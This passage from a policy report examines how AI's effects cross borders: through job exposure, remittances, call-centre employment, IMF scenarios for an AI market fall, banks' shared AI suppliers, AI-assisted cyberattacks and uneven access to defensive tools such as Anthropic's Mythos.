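| Exposure score alone | 76.9% | 81.2% | 61.1% |
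| Income per person alone | 83.7% | 87.4% | 59.9% |
| Income and share of office work | 86.3% | 90.8% | 67.0% |
| Income, office work and exposure score | 86.3% | 90.9% | 67.1% |

Income alone predicts the use of Claude and ChatGPT better than the exposure score does. Adding the exposure score to a country's income and share of office work barely improves the prediction. The tests therefore can't show whether people in Luxembourg use AI because their work suits it or because they can afford it. They also measure only use, which is weak evidence of whether workers gained or lost from AI.

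### The same job in different countries

The study's weakest assumption is probably that an occupation should get the same score in every country. A clerk in Singapore works on a computer all day, while a clerk in South Sudan may keep records on paper and lose power for hours, so AI could save the first clerk far more time.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) took the opposite approach in *Global Automation Atlas*. They used one list of 18,797 tasks for all 124 countries in their study and used a language model to assess, for each country, whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of each task at an acceptable cost. The share of tasks that met this test ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, a far wider gap than the one between Burundi and Luxembourg. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are not among the 141 countries because the ILO lacks suitable employment data for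 them.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Garg and colleagues count exposure to robots and ordinary software as well as AI, which is central to between 35% and 70% of the exposed tasks, depending on a country's income group. They also rely on a language model's information about working conditions in South Sudan, which may be limited, although they compared its answers with older measures and a second model.

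Still, their results suggest that fixed scores overstate how much AI can do in poor countries today. They also found that where technology can take over tasks in low-income countries, it is especially likely to replace workers rather than help them produce more.

### Money sent home from abroad

Remittances are payments that people working abroad send to their families. Murugan and colleagues reason that a country is indirectly exposed to AI's effects on jobs in another country if some of its families live partly on wages earned there.

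The remittance analysis covers 19 countries where remittances equal at least 10% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Tajikistan, the main example, received $6.80 billion in remittances in 2024, or 47.9% of its GDP. About 79% of its remittances come from Russia. Tajikistan's own exposure score is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of countries. Russia scores 0.298, and Germany, another source of remittances, scores 0.333. Taking remittances into account raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300.

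That last step cannot be reproduced, because neither the section on remittances nor the appendix on remittance data gives a formula for it. The published numbers do rule out the most obvious method, which would be to weight work at home and money from abroad by their size. Remittances are not part of GDP, so at 47.9% of GDP they make up 0.479 ÷ 1.479, or 32%, of the two together. If the countries sending the money score 0.300 on average, the result is

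0.68 × 0.222 + 0.32 × 0.300 = 0.247.

Using 47.9% as the weight instead gives 0.259. Even with that larger weight, the result would reach 0.300 only if the sending countries' average score were 0.38, and no country scores that high.

The figure makes more sense as the average score of the sending countries alone. Russia would contribute 0.79 × 0.298 = 0.235, and the other countries would need to average about 0.31 to reach 0.300, which is between Russia's score and Germany's. If this is how Murugan and colleagues calculated it, 0.300 describes the economies that Tajik families depend on and leaves out work in Tajikistan. That would matter even more for a country whose remittances are only 10% of GDP, because its score would change as much as if all its income came from abroad.

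Scores rise for 18 of the 19 countries. Any way of averaging would give this result, because the average of a low score and a higher one is above the low one. Migrants tend to go to richer countries, where more people work in offices.

The World Bank estimated the country-to-country flows for 2021 by dividing the total each country received according to where that country's migrants lived. Tajikistan's measured remittances that year were $2.92 billion, less than half the 2024 total, and Russia's share may have changed considerably since then.

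A more basic problem is that Russia's score covers its whole workforce, including accountants in Moscow. If most Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, AI can save little of their time, and their jobs are less exposed than the score suggests. They could still lose work if Russians who lost office jobs competed with them, or if a slump stopped construction. AI could also make Russia richer, and migrants might then send home more.

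If the money sent from Russia fell by 10%, whatever the cause, Tajik families would lose income equal to about 3.8% of the country's GDP (0.10 × 0.79 × 0.479). Russian employers and the Russian government make most of the decisions that could prevent this. Tajikistan's government could help people find work in other countries, but probably not quickly enough to replace so much income.

### Jobs in call centres

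Exposure scores describe what AI could do, but there is some evidence from call centres of what has happened to jobs so far. Chatbots can already answer many customers' questions, and companies in rich countries buy much of this work from abroad.

Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall in any earlier quarter since at least 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

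In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. After ChatGPT's release, they stalled or declined while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't explain the change. AI is a plausible cause, but the timing alone does not prove it, since companies may have cut call-centre staff for other reasons.

The Philippine industry association reports the opposite trend. It says employment rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and it expects slower growth of 2.8% in 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*).

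Both reports can be right. Suppose the world had 10 million call-centre jobs, 1.6 million of them in the Philippines. If the world total fell by 5% while the Philippines gained 100,000, other countries would have lost 600,000 of their 8.4 million jobs, or about 7%. The Philippine figure also covers work such as accounting and human resources, so some of the added jobs may not be in call centres. The association represents the companies, which have an interest in reassuring clients and recruits.

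AI may have cost jobs even though the total grew. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan notes that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without AI. He also cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. At that rate, a call centre needs 13% fewer people to resolve the same number of problems (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87), so employment grows only if the number of problems rises by more than 15%.

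So far the Philippines seems to have found enough extra work. Call-centre revenue rose 6.9% in 2025, faster than employment, so revenue per worker rose about 3%. That could reflect higher productivity, higher prices or a shift to more specialised services. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) also describes an industry whose export revenue is still rising while job growth slows.

The industry has lowered its 2028 employment target for all outsourced services from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan does not see this as evidence of an AI shock. The old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, but the industry grew by 3.7% in 2025.

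AI could even move more work to countries like the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Earlier research on the online marketplace eBay found that automatic translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If software can translate conversations in real time, an American company could hire support staff who speak little English. That would help workers in some countries but expose English-speaking countries such as Jamaica to new competitors.

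Jamaica's outsourcing industry shrank from 60,000 jobs to 40,000 in about two years, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Yoni Epstein, who heads the industry association, blames low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of workers, and says AI is not a cause. The association's previous president said large global companies had moved work to countries with better incentives. AI may still have played a smaller role, since the companies that left may also have automated some of the work.

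Jamaica and the Philippines have similar national scores, 0.27 and 0.25, yet the industry shrank by a third in Jamaica and grew in the Philippines. The scores cover whole workforces, so they are unlikely to predict what happens in a single industry. But losing 20,000 jobs in one industry is serious for a country of fewer than three million people, and the national score doesn't reflect that risk.

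Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who leave for another job go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to better-paid work in technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product), software or data.

The US government could also reduce this trade for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Punongbayan points to a bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator that would discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such rule took effect, which would make the effects of politics and AI hard to separate.

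### Disruption without the gains

The most exposed countries may also be best placed to benefit, because the same time savings that threaten some jobs can raise output in others. Developing economies, however, risk disruption that arrives faster than productivity gains, according to the ILO's summary of *Disruption without Dividend?*, its 2026 working paper with the World Bank on exposure in 135 countries. The ILO attributes this risk to poor digital access and differences in what people do at work.

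Poor digital access limits the gains from AI more than the losses. A call centre that serves foreign clients already has computers and a fast connection, so its clients can automate the work as easily as they could at home. But a village teacher who could use AI to prepare lessons may have no reliable internet.

Suppose a poor country has 1,000 workers who all produce the same amount. AI replaces 10 office workers, and the money that paid for their work now goes to a foreign software company. AI could also make 200 teachers, nurses and traders 5% more productive, but only 20 of them have the internet access they need to use it. The country loses the output of 10 workers and gains the output of one (20 × 0.05). If all 200 had access, the gain would equal the loss.

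Generative AI could automate only a small share of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. Roy reports in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* that the World Bank estimates this share to be over three times as high in rich countries. But Revelio Labs, citing an ILO working paper, notes that the most exposed jobs in lower-income countries are disproportionately entry-level office jobs, through which many women and young people find steady work. Campus Technology's *AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It* (2026) also reports the concern that AI could widen the gender gap at work.

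The national score does not reflect this problem because it weights each kind of work only by how many people do it. If 3% of workers have office jobs with a score of 0.60, those jobs add 0.018 to the national score, even if they are the main way a school leaver can get a steady wage. The ILO and the World Bank describe a risk that depends on the tasks people do and the access they have. The evidence from call centres is still too mixed to show how many countries this risk has already reached.

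## A fall in AI investment and shared AI suppliers in finance

Problems with AI can spread between countries through finance in two ways. First, investors may lose confidence in AI companies, which can reduce spending, trade and lending far from those companies' home countries. A fall in share prices can reach other countries within a day, whereas AI may take years to change the job market. Second, banks in many countries may rely on the same few AI suppliers, so that one failure disrupts all of them. The IMF has estimated the cost of a loss of confidence. There is some evidence of how banks use AI, but very little of how much harm a shared supplier's failure would do.

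### The IMF's scenarios

In October 2025 the IMF (2025) modelled a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit. Its January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) restated that the two together would lower world growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, from 3.3% in the main forecast to 2.9%.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) has three newer scenarios. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026), an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan, gives the main results.

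| Scenario | What happens | World output compared with the main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Market correction | AI disappoints, US shares fall 20% and credit tightens | 1.1% lower by 2028 |
| Strong returns | AI raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years | 0.6% higher by 2029, nearly 1% higher in the long run |
| Capacity bottleneck | Spending continues, but Asian hardware makers can't keep up | 0.2% higher by 2029 |

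The old figure of 0.4 points is the growth lost in a single year, while the new figure of 1.1% is how far output falls short by 2028, after the damage has built up. The higher figure therefore does not mean that the IMF considers the danger almost three times as great.

凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story, gives a different estimate, in which a crash takes up to 1.3 percentage points off world growth in 2028. This is hard to reconcile with output only 1.1% below the forecast, unless output was slightly above the forecast the year before. Igan gave the 1.1% figure herself, so it is probably the safer one. The IMF stresses that the crash scenario is not a forecast and does not say which scenario is most likely.

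### From share prices to spending, trade and credit

The correction begins when AI companies earn less than investors hoped. Their shares fall and they build fewer data centres, while companies in other industries spend less on adopting AI. Some equipment already bought becomes obsolete before anyone uses it.

When share prices fall, households that own shares become poorer and spend less. *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026) puts the value of the US stock market at 226% of yearly output, up from 132% in 2001. A 20% fall would wipe out wealth worth 45% of output (0.20 × 226%). Assuming shareholders spent 2 cents less for every dollar they lost, their spending would fall by 0.9% of US output.

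Adrian and Gourinchas also estimate that US shares are overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com boom around 2000. But the market is now 1.7 times as large relative to the economy, so losing that excess would destroy about 85% as much wealth, relative to output, as it would have then (0.5 × 1.7). More of the loss would also fall outside the United States, because foreigners have been buying a growing share of US stocks for a decade.

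When one country cuts AI investment, other countries export less, because most spending on AI equipment goes to imports. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for these imports, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. If both cut spending at the same time, chip exporters would have few other customers.

A fall in AI investment can hurt even countries with no AI industry, because investors who have lost money become more cautious and charge weaker borrowers higher interest or stop lending to them. In its January update, the IMF called the effect on growth highly uncertain because it depends on how credit and other financial markets react.

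AI companies' debts make that reaction harder to predict. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She also describes circular deals, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that then rents computing from it. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a customer. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such deals make it hard to gauge the real demand for AI.

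The largest companies can probably absorb big losses. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, said they entered the boom with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网. Smaller firms have less protection. In October, bonds of AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave came under pressure, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed selling shares to the public because of market volatility.

Shares in AI companies can fall even if AI works as promised. In its April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF noted that competition could hold down profits even if productivity rises. A small country that only buys AI would then get cheaper models but might also pay more to borrow. Georgieva adds that an alarming incident with a frontier model, or a cyberattack, could destroy confidence. Factory workers in Malaysia could therefore lose their jobs because of a technical failure that directly harmed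 only American companies.

### How the losses differ between countries

In the October 2026 correction, output is 1.8% below the main forecast in the US and 1.7% below in the Asian economies. If these economies together produce half of the world's output, a world loss of 1.1% implies that the rest of the world loses about 0.45% on average (0.5 × 1.75% + 0.5 × 0.45% = 1.1%). This fits Adrian and Gourinchas's view that a deeper fall would concentrate losses in technology-heavy regions such as the United States and Asia.

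The result supports the argument that AI risk lies mainly in the countries that build and supply AI, even when losses are measured as a share of each country's output. But some of those suppliers are smaller economies. Taiwan and Malaysia depend much more on AI-related exports than China does, so they could lose well over 1.7%.

The average for the rest of the world can also hide large differences. The table gives rough first-year losses for three hypothetical countries.

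| Country | What changes | First-year loss, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Chip exports worth 20% of GDP fall by a quarter; imported parts make up half their value | 2.5% |
| Commodity exporter | Metal exports worth 20% of GDP sell for 5% less | 1% |
| Foreign borrower | Foreign debt is 60% of GDP, a fifth falls due each year, and interest on new loans rises by 3 points | 0.36% |

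The chip exporter loses most from a fall in AI investment, though it has also gained most from the boom. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. The IMF expects chip sales to help the country grow by 3.3% in 2026 (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). A government that saves part of the income from the boom can use it to support workers and companies in a slump.

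The commodity exporter suffers because factories and builders around the world need less metal. A slump would probably also lower the price of oil, which would hurt oil exporters but help a copper exporter that imports its fuel.

The borrower's extra cost is only 0.36% of GDP because most of its debt is not yet due. If interest rates stayed high until it had replaced all its loans, the extra cost would reach 1.8% of GDP a year (0.60 × 3%). A greater danger is that lenders refuse to renew the loans at any interest rate. The country would then have to repay 12% of GDP within a year, and most governments would have to default or make severe cuts.

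Exchange rates could make this better or worse. In the IMF's correction scenario, the dollar weakens, which makes dollar debts cheaper to repay for countries whose currencies hold their value. But nervous investors could also move money out of emerging economies, weakening their currencies and raising their governments' borrowing costs. The dollar could therefore fall against the euro while rising against the currency of a heavily indebted country.

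Such a country may have gained little from the boom. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that energy importers with few links to the technology industry, many of them poor, already face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes because of the war in the Middle East. Now 32 economies account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

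None of the three countries can do much to prevent the fall, because it depends mostly on American companies and their investors. They also have different ways to limit the damage. Adrian and Gourinchas recommend cutting interest rates quickly if demand collapses. South Korea's central bank could probably do this. A central bank in a country with large foreign debts might avoid doing so, because lower rates could weaken the currency and make those debts harder to repay.

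### If AI succeeds

The strong-returns scenario adds nearly 1% to world output in the long run. Georgieva writes that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would add up to about 5%. The IMF's main forecast may already include some gains from AI, which would explain part of the difference. The gap also suggests that economists disagree widely about the size of the gains.

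Countries would share the gains from AI unevenly. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) warns that economies without the necessary electricity, internet access and institutions could fall behind. Many AI systems are also trained mainly on English-language data from rich countries and need a lot of adapting before they are useful elsewhere.

The bottleneck scenario is the most awkward for a country with foreign debt. Companies keep investing, but chipmakers can't meet the demand, so prices rise and the productivity gains come later. US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, and the US central bank raises its interest rate by about 0.7 points. If the hypothetical borrower paid the same increase on all its foreign debt, it would pay an extra 0.42% of GDP a year (0.60 × 0.7%). World output rises by only 0.2%, so a borrower whose output rose by the same percentage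 would be worse off.

A poor country with large foreign debts can therefore lose whether the boom lasts or ends, because its borrowing costs may rise either way.

### How shared suppliers could harm banks

A market fall could also interrupt AI services that banks use. An AI developer that relies on investors to cover its losses might have to close if they stop funding it, at the same time as the banks that use its models face more unpaid loans.

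The ECB examined banks' reliance on AI in November 2026. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score credit, detect fraud and manage investments. Even if they use it for different tasks, they can face the same risks when their AI comes from the same suppliers.

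In the simplest case, a supplier of fraud detection has an outage, and every bank that uses it has to choose between delaying payments and letting them through unchecked.

An error in a shared model can last a long time because nobody notices it at first. Suppose five banks use the same credit-scoring model, trained on years when property prices rose, and it rates loans to property developers as safer than they are. All five lend more, property prices rise further, and for a while few developers default, so the model appears to be right. When prices fall, all five banks have the same kind of bad loans. If they had used different models, some would probably have lent less and could have taken over customers from the banks in trouble.

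Similar models could also lead investors to make the same trades. Suppose 20 funds each hold $1 billion of a small country's government bonds, and investors normally trade $500 million of these bonds a day. After some bad news, each fund's model recommends selling a tenth of its holding. One fund's sale would be $100 million, or a fifth of a normal day's trade. If all 20 sell, the total is $2 billion, or four days' trade, and the price may fall sharply. The lower price may then lead the models to recommend further sales. Smaller countries' markets are more vulnerable because the same $2 billion of sales would be only 4% of a normal day's trade in a market that trades $50 billion a day.

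Funds that use the same model will not always act alike, however, because they have different clients and investment rules, and their managers can overrule the model's advice. Better AI could also help banks recognise risky borrowers and suspicious payments earlier, which would make a crisis less likely.

Writing for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, Cecchetti and colleagues (2025) rank the ways AI could worsen systemic risk. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first and the small number of suppliers second. The two problems make each other worse, since a supervisor who can't tell how a bank's model reaches its decisions will also struggle to tell whether two banks' models share a fault.

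### What the surveys measure

According to Eurostat figures in the ECB paper, roughly one in five EU companies was using some form of AI in 2025, and the share had grown by about 6.5 percentage points in a year. AI use was more common among companies in northern Europe than in the south and east. US surveys found it was more common in finance, information technology and professional services than in manufacturing. The paper warns that surveys are not directly comparable because they define AI differently and ask different groups of companies.

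The paper also cites Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude.ai website. The share of task-oriented conversations in which Claude carried out the work, instead of assisting the user, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. Those users do not necessarily work in finance, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the sector.

All these figures measure how widely people use AI, not how many banks depend on the same supplier.

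The ECB (2025) came closer to measuring dependence by holding 13 workshops with banks. Most of these banks had built their own AI models for credit and fraud detection but ran them on outside companies' clouds. For these uses, an outage at a cloud provider may well be a bigger shared risk than an error in a common model. This may not hold for chatbots and writing assistants, which banks are more likely to buy from outside.

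The ESRB (2026) says banks' resilience will depend partly on whether they know where they use AI, including in services they buy. Banks can also be exposed through their borrowers. If an online shop relies on the same AI supplier as its bank, a long outage could stop the bank's fraud checks and leave the shop unable to repay its loan.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand raised similar concerns for a small economy in May 2025. It warned that relying on a few outside AI providers could concentrate risk and create new channels for contagion. It also thought AI could make the financial system more stable, and called the overall effect uncertain. New Zealand's four largest banks belong to Australian groups, so a head office in Sydney or Melbourne may choose an American AI supplier for a bank whose failure would mostly harm New Zealanders.

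Both central banks describe how a crisis could happen, but neither has shown that shared AI has caused one. Their evidence is a good reason to find out which banks depend on which suppliers, but it is little help in estimating how likely a crisis is.

### What supervisors can require

Supervisors have the most power over the banks in their own country. They can require a bank to list its suppliers, keep a backup and show that it could change suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for banks' use of outside technology. Britain also gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose failure could affect many financial companies, according to the business magazine Raconteur.

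Under DORA, European authorities can demand information from a supplier they have designated as critical, inspect it and recommend changes, but they cannot force it to follow the recommendations. As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier. If the banks have no alternative, that order would cause the interruption it was meant to prevent.

The limits of these powers became clear in May 2026, when some US banks had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and European banks did not. *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks* (National Technology News) reports that the ECB planned to encourage the US banks to share their findings with European ones. The ECB supervises about 111 of the euro area's largest banks, including subsidiaries of American groups such as JPMorgan Chase. But it does not supervise AI developers, so it could not order Anthropic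 to give European banks access.

A supervisor in a smaller economy has even less influence, because a large AI company would lose little revenue if it left the country. The supervisor can still prepare banks for losing the supplier, for example by requiring each bank to keep an older credit-scoring model on its own computers and test it every year. The older model might make more mistakes, but the bank could keep lending if its foreign supplier failed or withdrew.

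## AI-assisted cyberattacks and access to defences

An attacker with an internet connection can try to break into a connected computer in any country. The attacker's country and the target's need not trade, lend to each other or share suppliers, so AI-assisted attacks can harm a country that uses no AI itself. In autumn 2026, British and American authorities warned that attackers were using AI tools more often, and reports of data breaches in Japan rose to several times their earlier level. The best AI tools for defence had gone first to a few hundred organisations, most of them in rich countries.

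### The rise in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about such attacks. The attackers used software designed for testing defences, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC did not say how many attacks there had been. It found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses.

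More AI-assisted attacks may not mean more attacks in total, because criminals who used to work by hand may have switched to AI. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that, as of November 3, experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of software flaws companies were fixing.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the commission's preliminary figures on these leaks.

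| Period in 2026 | Reported breaches | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each month from April to June | under 200 | under 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 52 |

The commission counts breaches regardless of which tools the attackers used. Nippon.com presents AI's role in many of them as likely, not as established.

AI may be contributing to cyberattacks by helping hackers work in languages they don't know. Japanese companies used to be difficult targets because few foreign hackers knew Japanese, but AI has removed that barrier, according to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*. If so, countries whose languages have few speakers, such as Estonia or Iceland, may be losing the same protection.

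On December 5, the FBI issued a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including governments and police forces. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of an executive order.) The warning ties the attacks to AI more firmly than the Japanese figures do, because it draws on victims' reports and the FBI's own investigations, which found traces of a particular AI tool. But the FBI did not say who was responsible or which American agencies the attackers had targeted, as Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) points out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

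The British and American agencies identify AI tools but give no totals, and Japan's totals aren't broken down by tool. AI probably contributed to the rise, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

### Rich targets and weak ones

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. They name many of their victims on their own websites, which gives a rough count by country. SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* (2025) counted more than 6,500 victims in 2025 by the autumn, nearly half of them in four rich countries.

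| Country | Victims named in 2025 | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,284 | 6.7 |
| Canada | 303 | 7.3 |
| Germany | 276 | 3.3 |
| United Kingdom | 222 | 3.2 |

The United States has by far the most victims, but Canada has slightly more per person. Gangs mainly use these sites to pressure victims who have not paid, so a company that pays quickly may never appear on them.

Criminals' preference for rich countries fits the NCSC's finding, reported by HSToday, that they look for organisations that are likely to pay, would suffer badly from downtime or hold sensitive data.

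Other measures show higher rates of attack in poorer regions. DFRLab's *The Impact of Corruption on Cybersecurity* (2024) cites research in which Latin America and the Caribbean had the most attacks per internet user, and Africa had the most per institution. These figures are older than those from the ransomware sites, and they count attacks, including ones that may have failed, whereas the sites list victims. The two patterns can both be true if attackers often try weak targets but earn most of their money from rich ones.

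A simple calculation shows why attackers might want both. Suppose criminals compare the average income from an attempt with its cost.

| Target | Chance of success | Payment | Average income | Profit if an attempt costs $5,000 | Profit if it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and well defended | 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | $15,000 | $19,900 |
| Rich and weak | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | $195,000 | $199,900 |
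| Poor and weak | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $900 |

The best target for hackers is a rich country with weak computer security. The hacking group Qilin describes Japan this way, calling its security among the weakest in the world (News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*), but Qilin is a criminal gang and not a neutral source.

Cheaper attacks change the last row most. A poor clinic is not worth attacking at $5,000 per attempt, but it is at $100. The criminals' gain is small, but $10,000 could be several months' wages for the clinic's staff. If AI keeps reducing the cost of attacks, poorer countries could see a larger relative increase than rich ones. All the figures by country are from before autumn 2026, so they cannot show whether this has begun.

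### What national counts leave out

Britain was handling four "nationally significant" cyber incidents a week in spring 2026, or about 52 a quarter, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports 90 incidents with the potential to cause national harm in a single quarter. New Zealand has about five million people and Britain nearly 70 million, so New Zealand's reported rate per person is more than 20 times Britain's, probably because the two agencies define a serious incident differently.

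Victims also report their losses to different organisations. New Zealand's agency recorded direct losses of NZ$3.2 million in that quarter, or about NZ$13 million a year at that rate. New Zealand banks reported fraud losses of NZ$265 million in the year to October 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Months, not years away*. Not all fraud is computer crime, but the gap suggests that the agency hears about only a small part of the losses.

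Reporting rules can also make one country look worse than another. Japan's legal duty to report breaches reveals many cases, although its figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. A country with no such duty, and no agency to receive reports, may record almost no breaches and therefore look safe.

One attack can also produce many reports. On November 13, attackers breached a customer-data service run by the Japanese company Plaid, affecting about 2,200 companies that used it, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed its own report, the total would have exceeded the 2,094 reports the commission received from April to mid-October. The private survey behind that article found 52 breaches at such service providers in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. Part of the rise in Japan may therefore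 come from attacks on shared suppliers, which companies depend on in the same way as they depend on a common cloud region.

### Who received Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Mythos 5 model that it suspended in June. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026), Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company instead gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

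The first group had about 50 members, most of them American. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was the only known user outside the United States until shortly before June. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access or at least a briefing.

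On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not publish a list of countries, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats the 14 that the Financial Times had named:

| Region | Countries named |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
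| North America | Canada |

No country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia is on the list. India is the only listed country that is not rich, and only a few Indian organisations received access (Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026)). All but India and Switzerland are close American allies. Size seems to have mattered less, since New Zealand is included and Brazil and Indonesia are not.

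Anthropic said it chose partners for the reach of their software. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with 200 places. But a country of five million could hardly qualify with software that only its own tax office uses, however badly that software needed checking.

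Organisations outside the project still had some options. Anthropic had recently released Claude Security, a product that uses public models such as Opus 4.8 to search software for flaws and suggest repairs. Trusted security teams could also request the search tools Anthropic had built for its partners. OpenAI had given GPT-5.5, which the Financial Times describes as having similar capabilities, to a larger group of trusted partners. A government left out of Glasswing therefore lacked the best tool for a time, but other tools were available.

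Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individual developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners, at most 0.2% of that number. It also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Early access was useful mainly as a head start, and a country outside the project could benefit from it only through the repairs partners made.

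### Why fixes arrive late

Companies and governments all over the world depend on much of the same software, so one company's repairs can protect millions of people elsewhere. When a Glasswing partner repairs an operating system, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update gets the same protection as a bank in New York. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

An update protects only those who install it, and publishing it can alert attackers to the flaw it fixes. The NCSC expects that by 2027 AI tools will almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack security fixes. The number of fixes is also rising. In November the agency's head, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month.

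Small administrations find it harder to keep up with security updates because much of the work is the same however many computers they have. Suppose 300 fixes arrive in a month, and someone needs half an hour to check that each one will not break anything. That is 150 hours of work, whether the office has 200 computers or 50,000. The checks would take 5% of the roughly 3,200 monthly working hours of a 20-person IT department, but 47% of the 320 hours of a two-person department. The smaller office will probably postpone some updates, including a few important ones.

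Old systems add to the delay. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) calls the backlog of neglected problems "technical debt", which builds up when organisations choose short-term gains over solid products. An office may avoid an update because it would break a 15-year-old benefits program, and replacing that program may cost more than the office's yearly budget.

The NCSC has since shortened the time it considers safe for installing fixes. On December 1, after two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, it advised organisations to install fixes within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An IT office with two employees can't install fixes that quickly at night or at weekends unless updates are automatic.

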